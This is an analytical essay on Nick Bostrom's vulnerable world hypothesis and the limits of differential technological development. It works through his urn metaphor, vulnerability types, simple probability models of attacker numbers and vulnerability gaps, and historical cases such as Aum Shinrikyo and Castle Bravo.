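# The Vulnerable World Hypothesis and the Limits of Differential Technological Development

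## The hypothesis and the four kinds of vulnerability

Differential technological development is the policy of slowing technologies that endanger people and speeding up the ones that protect against them, so that protection arrives first or soon after. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that if invention goes on for long enough, it will produce capabilities that make a worldwide disaster extremely likely, unless states first become far better at policing their own citizens and at cooperating with one another. Both ideas come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published the first in 2002 and the second in 2019, when he worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The policy is worth pursuing only if people can manage the order in which inventions arrive, but the hypothesis raises the possibility of inventions for which a better order would not be enough.

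### The 2002 principle

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential. He began his advice on technology by doubting that bans could reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers and little surveillance. Bans are easiest to evade when the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can tolerate some cheating because a few cheats do little damage, but a single violation of a ban on microscopic machines that copy themselves in the natural environment could end humanity.

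On this view, people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. So Bostrom proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while hastening beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He wanted defensive nanotechnology in place before many independent powers acquired offensive systems, since a secret that many parties share is very hard to contain. In biotechnology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, except where a country "we identify as responsible" makes them and so widens its lead, an exception that depends heavily on who "we" refers to.

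Bostrom later turned the principle into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and repeated it in 2019, crediting the 2002 paper. The formula calls for retarding the *development* of dangerous technologies, whereas the original sentence refers to their *implementation*. Slowing development is more demanding, because a government can hold back the use of a technique its scientists already understand, but to slow development it has to discourage them from finding out. The 2002 text uses both words within a few lines, so Bostrom was probably tidying the wording rather than changing his mind.

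### The urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human inventiveness to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it, because they cannot un-invent things.

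"By default" means that a black ball destroys a civilization that carries on as usual, so the definition allows that a defence may be possible. The phrase "that invents it" excludes cases such as European ships and weapons, which were a catastrophe for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, because those peoples had not invented them. Bostrom knows of no human civilization that its own inventions have destroyed outright, though some local populations, such as the Easter Islanders, may have come close by cutting down their forests. He takes "technology" as broadly as he can, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines.

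Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to draw. The results have been good. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have also risen in the last two centuries. A long run of white balls is some evidence that black ones are rare, but it is weaker evidence about the parts of the urn that no one has reached.

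In this simple form, the urn leaves no room for differential technological development, because nobody can choose to draw the safe balls first if every colour is a complete surprise. Bostrom recognises this and refines the metaphor. The balls might have different textures that offer some clue to their colour. Elastic bands might join some of them, so that pulling one out drags out others. The urn should be long and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others. And many people are reaching in at once, all after money, fame and citations. The first two changes give people some basis for choosing which balls to draw, but the principle is hard to carry out with so many people drawing.

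### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration begins on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in his newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. Physicists later found that a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either one is slow, hard and costly. Bostrom asks readers to suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current from a battery through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

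Szilard's first thought in this imaginary history is secrecy. If he asks other physicists not to publish but won't tell them why, few will listen. If he does tell them, he has spread the secret. Ordinary progress in physics also makes the idea easier to reach each year, until any inventive science student could think of it. So he goes to Albert Einstein, as the real Szilard did, and through Einstein to President Roosevelt. Suppose the government is convinced and bans nuclear physics outside its own guarded laboratories, and the ban survives in the courts even though nobody may explain its purpose in public. Universities then have to close their physics departments and dismiss the students and staff, who wonder what the secret is. Some of them work it out. One tells a colleague to impress him, and another publishes on purpose, believing the ban is useless or wrong. Employees of the government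 laboratories let things slip, spies carry the idea abroad, and physicists in other countries discover it independently.

If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of giving a secret away, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. If *p* is 1 per cent and three hundred people know the secret, the chance is already about 95 per cent, even if none of them is malicious. Bostrom uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for the case in which everybody shares the same goal but people judge the evidence differently. If enough of them can act alone, someone will probably take even a very unwise step.

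The authorities might instead try to remove the ingredients, and after nuclear explosions in a few cities the public would probably support them. But no civilization can give up metal. A government could ban glassmaking and confiscate window panes, but pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years. It could seize batteries, but people would have hidden some before the police came. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who merely want to see what happens would destroy many cities. The survivors would leave the towns and live without glass or electricity, among informers and police raids, and anyone who kept forbidden materials would be executed on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has declined so far that no one can assemble a bomb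 from scrap, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

Secrecy fails in this story because the discovery is easy to repeat, and the ban on materials fails because the materials are everywhere. Neither was true of real nuclear weapons. Fissile material is scarce, which gave treaties and anti-proliferation efforts something to control. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons, and experts believed that no non-state group had ever possessed one. The thought experiment shows how much of the world's safety from private nuclear attack depends on a fact of physics that nobody chose and that Szilard could not have known on his walk. It is not evidence that the urn contains an invention as bad as easy nukes.

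### The exact claim

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has by then sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The hypothesis doesn't specify a date or a particular technology. Bertrand Russell raised a similar question in the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, though he was considering only nuclear war. He asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must bring about its own destruction (Hansard, 1945).

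Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition and describes it by three features. First, states have a limited capacity for *preventive policing*. They cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns. Murders, for example, still happen in well-run countries. Second, the world has a limited capacity for *global governance*, because it has no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have a recognizably human range of *diverse motivations*. Many act largely from self-interest, for money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy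 civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations have long used "anarchy" to mean the absence of an authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers gaps in a state's control over its own residents. It treats anarchy as a matter of degree, which is why the hypothesis includes the word "sufficiently". How far the world would have to move away from anarchy depends on the danger it faces.

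"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is roughly 1.2 billion people today. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population alive at the time. In the Great Depression, by comparison, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less and had mostly recovered within a few years.

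Bostrom sets the hypothesis's threshold below human extinction, though he also names a version set at extinction, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis. He uses the lower threshold because he wants to ask whether life in the default condition could turn out badly enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. Someone who distrusts state surveillance, for example, might still accept a great deal of it if nothing else would stop the occasional destruction of whole regions. The lower threshold also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, so a reader can accept it without believing that humanity is likely to die out.

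### Four ways to be vulnerable

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's model for a **Type-1** vulnerability. In this type, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual (individuals or small groups with very unusual motives) makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, terrorism would become a much graver problem, but most cities would probably survive, so the case might not qualify. A germ that kills billions from a single release would qualify even if it took the same five people a year to make. If each attack ruins only one city, devastation takes hundreds of attacks, but the attackers don't need to coordinate.

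A technology that only a few actors control can also be dangerous if it gives them a reason to use it. In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and face incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike", a Cold War with slightly different weapons technology. In the real Cold War, the two superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Many strategists credit the relative stability of the later decades to each side's expectation, from about the mid-1960s, that it could hit back after a surprise attack, largely because no attacker could hope to find all the missile submarines. Suppose instead that submarines were easy to track, that warheads were more fragile, so that one explosion destroyed others over a wider area, and that launches were so hard to detect that nobody could fire on warning. Whichever side struck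 first could then destroy the other and come through more or less unharmed, or would at least believe it could. Fear that the other side was about to attack would be enough to lead either government to strike, even if neither wanted a war.

This counterfactual is closer to history than easy nukes. Bostrom cites a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when American forces could identify Soviet submarines by hull number. Bostrom also noted in 2019 that better sensors, data processing and drones were again threatening to weaken deterrence. Scholars still disagree about how near the real Cold War came to disaster. Lundgren (2013), which Bostrom cites, estimates the chance of avoiding a war between the superpowers at below one half, while Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the danger was always very low. This type of vulnerability does not depend on who is right,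 because it requires only a possible technology that would have made the odds much worse. The incentive could also be gain rather than fear, since conquest might become profitable again if some new industry made land or raw materials far more valuable.

In the third kind, a **Type-2b** vulnerability, a great many actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom calls his example "worse global warming". When he wrote, typical forecasts gave a rise of 3 to 4.5°C by 2100 if nobody took significant action. Had the climate been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the figure might have been 15 or 20°C. If fossil fuel had also been cheaper and more abundant, clean energy more expensive, and artificial cooling of the planet unworkable, ordinary driving, heating and farming would have threatened civilization. Bostrom admits in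 a note that such a sensitive climate would probably have prevented complex life from evolving, and he offers a less remote variant. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that thinned the ozone layer, are also potent greenhouse gases, and industry might have found far more uses for them than it did, with delayed and dramatic effects on the climate.

In both Type-2 cases, ordinary motives are enough to cause the harm. Cars would not warm the planet if only one driver in a million chose to drive, and a handful of nuclear states would be no great worry if only one government in a million would ever launch a first strike. In Type-1 cases, the motive is rare. Hardly anyone wants to blow up a city, but if the means are within reach of enough people, those people are bound to include a few who do.

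Bostrom added **Type-0** for accidents, numbering it zero because it is the limiting case of Type-1, with no ill-intentioned actors. In a Type-0 case, a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering it leads by default to devastation that nobody intended. Two historical cases come close. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute nothing. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) puts the excess alone at about 600 times the Hiroshima blast and counts more than a thousand people with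 serious radiation exposure. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

Even so, a world in which the 1945 test did ignite the air would not be a clear Type-0 case. Suppose the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition and needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. That would be a coordination failure involving a gamble, which makes it Type-2a. Bostrom sees the same problem in a race to build superintelligent machines, where a leading developer may have to choose between launching before its system is safe and falling behind a rival who takes greater risks. He counts a case as Type-0 only if the key actors would proceed even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they mistakenly believe that the benefits exceed the costs. His clearer example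 is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle-physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analysed this possibility put the chance at practically zero, but their analysis could contain a flaw, as the Castle Bravo analysis did.

Type-0 fits the hypothesis less well than the other three kinds. Bostrom includes the semi-anarchic default condition in his definitions of those three, but he has to leave it out of his definition of Type-0, because even a world with flawless police and a single government could destroy itself by doing something everyone mistakenly agreed was a good idea. Strong governance might help indirectly, by stopping other laboratories from rushing in once one had decided to wait. But Bostrom claims only that policing and governance together would deal with *most*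 vulnerabilities.

### Opening, closing and stabilizing

A vulnerability opens when the dangerous capability arrives. In "easy nukes", this happens when somebody discovers how to cause a nuclear explosion using simple materials such as glass and a battery. The vulnerability closes when technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. It can also close if people lose the ability to make the bombs, although the danger could persist if they still have a stockpile.

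The period of vulnerability runs from the time *t*₁ when a danger arrives to the time *t*₂ when adequate protection does. Bostrom had already used the phrase in *Existential Risks* for the gap between dangerous self-copying nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Differential technological development shortens the period by making *t*₁ later and *t*₂ earlier. If protection comes first, there is no period of vulnerability. If protection never comes and technology does not regress, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom says that the principle is not a solution on its own when the period is permanent or very long.

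The world is stabilized against a vulnerability when it has moved far enough from the default condition, and in the right way, to keep the vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. The dangerous capability remains, and there may be no technical defence against it. In "safe first strike", for instance, a global authority could have the weapons dismantled and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilds them. A first strike would still succeed if anyone could launch one, so the danger would return if the authority weakened. People therefore have to keep managing a stabilized vulnerability until it is closed, which removes the problem.

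Bostrom lists four theoretical routes to safety: restrict technological development, change the distribution of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two, and differential technological development belongs to the first. He therefore relies mainly on policing and governance, and the policing he describes includes constant surveillance of everyone.

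### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question and gives no probability, but he says that, given the available evidence, it would be unreasonable "to be at all confident" that it is false. So no one can simply assume that it is false to defend further invention under the present world order, or that it is true to justify changing that order. Even if the hypothesis is true, that would not mean civilization is doomed, because people might leave the default condition in time.

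Bostrom also gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance or world government. He thinks the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen both, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He warns briefly that despots could become safe from rebellion, that majorities could leave dissenters nowhere to hide, and that a world government could fall into the wrong hands with no rival left to demonstrate a better alternative. He explains that he is brief because these dangers are already well known, not because he thinks they are slight. Because he neither estimates the probability nor weighs the harms, the 2019 argument alone is not enough for a legislature to decide whether to build the surveillance.

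## How few attackers would be enough

Bostrom's argument for watching everyone depends mostly on Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a few people with very unusual motives can use a weapon of mass destruction. Estimating whether the world contains enough of these people mostly requires multiplication.

### Counting the attacks

The expected number of successful attacks is *N* × *w* × *a* × *s*, where *N* is the population, *w* is the share of people willing to carry out the attack, *a* is the share of those people who are able to, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For *w*, Bostrom thinks it plausible that "more than one person in a million" belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. He gives no figures for *a* and *s*, but if a tenth of the 8,000 could make a city-destroying bomb and half of those succeeded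 in using one, they would destroy 400 cities.

If each bomb killed a million people, the total would be 400 million, or 5 per cent of the world's population. Reaching the 15 per cent in the definition of devastation would take an average of 3 million deaths per city. The definition's alternative criterion, a lasting halving of world GDP, might be easier to meet, since large cities produce so much of the world's output and survivors would be fleeing the remaining cities. The example is close enough to the threshold that different assumptions could change the result.

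One in a million is a guess, but Bostrom expects the number to be above zero because people vary so much in character and circumstances that, for any reckless or self-defeating act, some fraction will choose it. He also expects more people to think of an attack once somebody has carried one out, so *w* could rise after the first.

A thought experiment in *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) helps show how much depends on *w*. In world A, nearly everyone can get many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In world B, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can get it. World B could still be more dangerous, even though its technology looks safer. If nobody in world A wanted to use the weapons, and one person in a million in world B did, a world B of 8 billion people would contain 2,000 people willing and able to destroy it, while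 world A would contain none.

### Easier weapons and worse ones

The more damage each attack does, the fewer attackers it takes to devastate civilization. Bostrom describes two scenarios that differ only in what a five-person team can make in a year. The bombs in "moderately easy nukes" would probably leave most cities standing. In "moderately easy bio-doom", only one team anywhere has to succeed in making the germ, so he expects civilization to last a few years at most under present conditions. Civilization is also clearly vulnerable in "very easy nukes", where anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon.

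The table below shows the trade-off in numbers, with 1.2 billion deaths as the threshold for devastation. The figures rest on the same assumption as before, that one in twenty willing people is both able and successful.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed | Willing people needed | Share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 24,000 | 3 in a million |
| 10 million | 120 | 2,400 | 1 in 3.3 million |
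| 100 million | 12 | 240 | 1 in 33 million |
| 1 billion | 2 | 40 | 1 in 200 million |
| Everyone | 1 | 20 | 1 in 400 million |

Twenty willing people would produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one success would be only about 63 per cent. If the attempts are independent and the expected number of successes is λ, that chance is roughly 1 − e^(−λ). Raising it to 95 per cent would take three expected successes, or sixty willing people.

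The table also assumes that willingness doesn't depend on the size of the crime, which can't be right. Someone who wants revenge against one city may not want to kill his own family, and an extortionist needs survivors who can pay him. Bostrom partly concedes this when he compares "easy nukes" with hacking. Criminals already extort money by shutting down city services, and others break into computers out of ideology or curiosity, but he says that far fewer people would set off a nuclear weapon. So as weapons become more destructive, both the number of attackers needed and the number willing to attack fall. The argument holds only if the number needed falls faster, and nobody has measured either.

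### Why halving the residual does so little

One response would be to reduce the number of people who want to carry out such attacks. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, the apocalyptic residual, would directly reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He is estimating the chance that civilization is devastated, and even if half as many attackers meant half as many attacks, those may still be more than enough to devastate it.

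The estimate follows from uncertainty about how destructive the next black ball would be. Devastation follows if the actual size of the residual, *A*, is at least as large as the size needed to cause it, *K*. Nobody knows *K* in advance because it depends on the technology. Bostrom suggests a log-uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over the orders of magnitude of *K*. *K* is then as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If the possible values begin at *K*min and cover *R* orders of magnitude, and *A* lies within that range, the probability of devastation is log₁₀(*A*/*K*min)/*R*.

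Halving *A* subtracts log₁₀(2)/*R* from that probability. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30, this is a reduction of 10 percentage points if *R* is 3 and 5 points if *R* is 6. Bostrom describes a technology that might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, with roughly equal probability. Those cases span just under four orders of magnitude, so halving *A* would reduce the probability by about 8 points.

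A drop of 5 percentage points cuts the risk by about 5 per cent only if devastation was almost certain beforehand. If *R* is 6 and the initial probability is 50 per cent, a 5-point drop removes a tenth of the risk, but if the initial probability is 10 per cent, it removes half. Halving the residual therefore removes the largest share of the risk when the residual is already near the bottom of the range.

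Reducing the number of attackers also lowers the risk substantially when one success is enough but success is unlikely. With 0.1 expected successes, halving the number of attackers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. With ten, the chance falls only from almost 100 per cent to 99.3. Bostrom allows for an exception that fits this pattern. In the first few years of a dangerous biological technique, perhaps only trained staff in one kind of laboratory could use it, and screening applicants more closely could then reduce the risk meaningfully.

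The same calculation applies to ability and success, because the factors multiply together. Halving the number of people who can get the weapon, or the share of attempts that work, would also lower the probability of devastation by 5 to 10 percentage points. A tenfold reduction in any factor would lower it by 33 points if *R* is 3 and 17 if *R* is 6. This is largely why Bostrom asks for such extremely reliable policing. But the log-uniform prior expresses ignorance, and someone who knew more about a particular technology should replace it. If engineers could show that a weapon needed about 5,000 willing people to devastate the world, and there were 8,000, halving the residual would prevent the disaster.

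### Who has wanted to do it

The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group whose leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the group had to bring on the apocalypse. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) recounts that the group turned to violence after failing to win seats in the Japanese parliament, and that it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and even a machine to cause earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both organizations would probably have used them.

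Kallenborn and Ackerman identify several ideologies that could motivate people to kill all or most of humanity. Some groups think that a corrupt world has to be destroyed before a better one can begin. Some radical environmentalists want humanity gone for the sake of other species, and in 1989 a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. A group called RISE planned to kill everyone except a small band of revolutionaries, who would then repopulate the Earth. One philosophical view is that ending all human life would be a kindness because it would end suffering, though Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

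These people have different aims. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four possible ones: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. RISE would not have wanted a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable, so it counts toward *w* for some weapons and not for others, a difference that a single figure such as one in a million doesn't reflect.

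Actual attacks with biological agents have been rare and mostly ineffective. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite a count of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which caused one death, and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. The only one of the 42 to kill anyone was the mailing of anthrax letters in the United States in 2001, which killed five people. Many of the recorded events were hoaxes or threats. *From pandemics to preparedness* (2025) gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* (2023) finds 123 events involving such agents between 1990 and 2020, which is the highest of these counts but still only about four a year worldwide.

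These counts don't measure *w* directly, because they include only people who tried, with the weapons they could get. We would see roughly the same counts if 8,000 people were willing to use an easy doomsday weapon but almost none of them could make a difficult one, or if only eighty people were willing.

### Sotos's model

A yearly rate is more useful than a single total, because people who are willing and able may wait for years, and new ones keep appearing. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, builds a model around such a rate. John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to estimate how long a civilization able to communicate across interstellar space would last before it destroyed itself. His model has two parameters. *E* is the number of "entities" (people, groups or states) that control some means of ending civilization,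 and *P* is the chance that any one of them will use it in a given year. If they act independently and the first use is always fatal, the probability that civilization survives for *y* years is

*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

When *P* is small, *EP* is the expected number of fatal acts per year. The median survival time is then about 0.7/(*EP*) years, and the mean is less than 1/(*EP*). Sotos puts *E* at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. With *E* at 2, *P* must be no higher than 0.00035 for the world to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

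Biotechnology could make *E* far larger. To estimate how much, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers published from 2008 to 2015 and indexed under "genetic techniques". He found about 1.56 million different author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If some new technique gave even 10,000 people the power to end civilization, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using it, civilization would have a 1 per cent chance of ending within ten years and a median survival time of 700 years. With all 180,000 authors and the same *P*, the median falls to about 39 years. These figures are for a constant *E*; if *E* grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years becomes about 190.

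Sotos concludes that median survival is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. That conclusion depends on his values for *P*, which he chose for illustration. He counts authors to estimate how many people might be able to use a technique that does not yet exist, and he says that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. The model does show how demanding the requirement becomes. With a million capable people, keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years requires each of them to have an annual chance of attacking below one in a billion, which he suspects human nature may rule out.

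The model also uses the same *P* for everybody, although people differ. If even one capable person is certain to act, *P* for that person is 1 and civilization has no chance of surviving under the formula. Sotos points out that variation around a given average always makes survival less likely, so he regards his results as a best case. That is true of differences between people, but uncertainty about *P* makes survival more likely. If there is an even chance that *P* is zero for everyone and an even chance that it is two in ten million, the average is still one in ten million, but the probability of survival never falls below one half.

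### Whether rare motives defeat the argument

Very few people want a catastrophe, and those who do are seldom good at biology. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". The article notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concludes that having the skill doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use it.

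That is reassuring about biologists, but it hardly tests Bostrom's figure. At the current rate, about 250,000 people would earn American doctorates in the field over twenty-five years. If one person in a million is willing to attack, the expected number of willing attackers among them is 0.25. Among the 1.56 million authors Sotos counted, it is between one and two. An almost clean record is therefore consistent with a rate of one in a million, and also with one in a hundred million. The two rates would predict clearly different numbers of attackers only if the skill spread much further. Among 100 million capable people, for example, the expected number would be a hundred at the higher rate and one at the lower.

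Kallenborn and Ackerman add a better reason for thinking that the same people rarely have both the motive and the ability. They accept that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But a lone individual would find this much harder than a group would, and the members of a group usually have to share the motive. That requires an ideology that can persuade several competent people to accept the end of the world, and such ideologies are far rarer than private despair or delusion. This applies directly to "moderately easy bio-doom", which needs a team of five. The odds of finding five such people together are still higher than one in a million multiplied by itself five times, because members recruit one another.

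The objection could succeed for city-destroying weapons. If *w* were a hundred times smaller than Bostrom suggests and the other numbers from the opening example stayed the same, the 8,000 willing people would become 80, and the 400 lost cities would become four. Losing four cities would be among the worst events in history, but it would not devastate civilization as he defines it. Governments would also have time to react between attacks, although other people would have time to decide to copy the earlier ones.

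When one successful attack is enough, the same hundredfold reduction barely lowers the risk. Four expected successes still give a 98 per cent chance of at least one, and society could not use the first to prepare for a second. If a tenth of the willing are still able to attack and half of those succeed, keeping the chance below 1 per cent would require the expected number of willing people in the whole world to be no more than about 0.2. If the expected number were five, the chance would be 22 per cent. That is short of "extremely likely", but five new people each decade would raise it to about 92 per cent over a century.

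In this case, lack of skill protects the world better than lack of motive, as long as the weapon remains hard to make. If only one willing person in 100,000 could make it, 8,000 willing people would produce 0.04 expected successes, or about a 4 per cent chance of disaster. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or a global collapse to be extremely low in the near to medium term, because terrorists' ambition has so far vastly exceeded their capability. A Type-1 vulnerability is by definition a technology that has closed that gap, so their judgement is about how soon one might arrive. In 1995, Aum had the motive, money and recruits. According to Transformer, its members planned to spread the sarin as an aerosol, which could have killed hundreds or thousands, but they ended up puncturing plastic bags of it with umbrella tips.

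## What changing the order of inventions can achieve

Aum Shinrikyo had the motive for mass murder but lacked the skill, and skill matters less as techniques improve. Differential technological development aims to have protection in place before attackers need so little skill. Bostrom argues that the policy makes sense even if people are bound to build everything that can be built. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, discusses a version of this assumption called the technology completion conjecture, in which people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them unless research more or less stops. On this view, a ban can only postpone an invention, but postponing one invention while hastening another can change which comes first.

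Sandberg uses vaccines to show how the order of inventions can matter. Records of inoculation against smallpox in China go back to 1549, and the practice may be centuries older. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Had they come first, he thinks, the New World could have escaped its great epidemics. People would still have ended up with both inventions, but millions more would have survived. This also depends on Europeans sharing the vaccine, which they might not have done.

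### What better timing gains

Ideally, protection arrives before the danger. If that's impossible, shortening the gap between them makes it more likely that other countermeasures, or luck, will be enough for civilization to survive until protection arrives.

A delay may also mean that society is better prepared when the danger arrives. Bostrom says this depends on society getting better at handling dangerous inventions over the long term. If institutions are getting worse, delay does harm. Even without a trend, the circumstances of an invention can matter. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, nine months before the Second World War began, so governments first developed the bomb as a wartime secret. If the discovery had come ten years later, they would have faced the same physics in peacetime.

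Finally, delay has some value even if devastation is unavoidable, because people get to live in the meantime. Bostrom observes that many would prefer the disaster to come after they and the people they love have died.

### How much a shorter gap is worth

Suppose that, as long as nobody has adequate protection, the risk of disaster is a constant *h* per year. Divide a period of vulnerability lasting *G* years into *n* equal parts. Civilization survives each part with a probability of about 1 − *hG*/*n*, and survives all of them with a probability of about (1 − *hG*/*n*)^*n*. As *n* grows, this approaches exp(−*hG*), so the chance of disaster during the whole period is

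*P* = 1 − exp(−*hG*).

If *h* is 2 per cent and *G* is ten years, *P* is about 18 per cent. Cutting *G* to four years lowers *P* to about 8 per cent.

| Yearly risk *h* | 10-year gap | 4-year gap | 1-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 20% | 86% | 55% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 86% | 39% |

Cutting the gap from ten years to four removes more than half of the danger when the yearly risk is small, but barely helps when it is 50 per cent. The vulnerable world hypothesis is about dangers with a high yearly risk. For example, Bostrom's estimate that civilization would last only a few years in "moderately easy bio-doom" suggests a yearly risk of tens of per cent. At 50 per cent a year, keeping *P* below 5 per cent requires a gap of no more than about five weeks, so protection practically has to come first.

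The formula depends on the danger appearing all at once, staying constant, and disappearing when protection arrives. It also depends on being able to change the date of one invention without changing the date of the other, which often won't be possible. If researchers can't start work on a vaccine until they have the germ, delaying the germ by a year also delays the vaccine by a year, and the gap stays the same. Once a danger has arrived, slowing all research makes the gap longer.

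The yearly risk could also change during the gap. If it rises steadily from zero to 4 per cent over ten years, as a technique spreads, the total risk over ten years is still about 18 per cent, but the risk over a four-year gap is only about 3 per cent. If it falls steadily from 4 per cent to zero, perhaps because people were least prepared at the beginning, the risk over four years is about 12 per cent.

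When a risk changes over time, the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the risk rates over time, takes the place of *hG*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses this method for advanced AI. In his scenario, based on the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, development takes eighteen months at full speed, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A year's pause at the start adds only about 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the early systems pose little danger, and safety research during that year makes every later system safer. The size of that benefit is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would only add a year of exposure.

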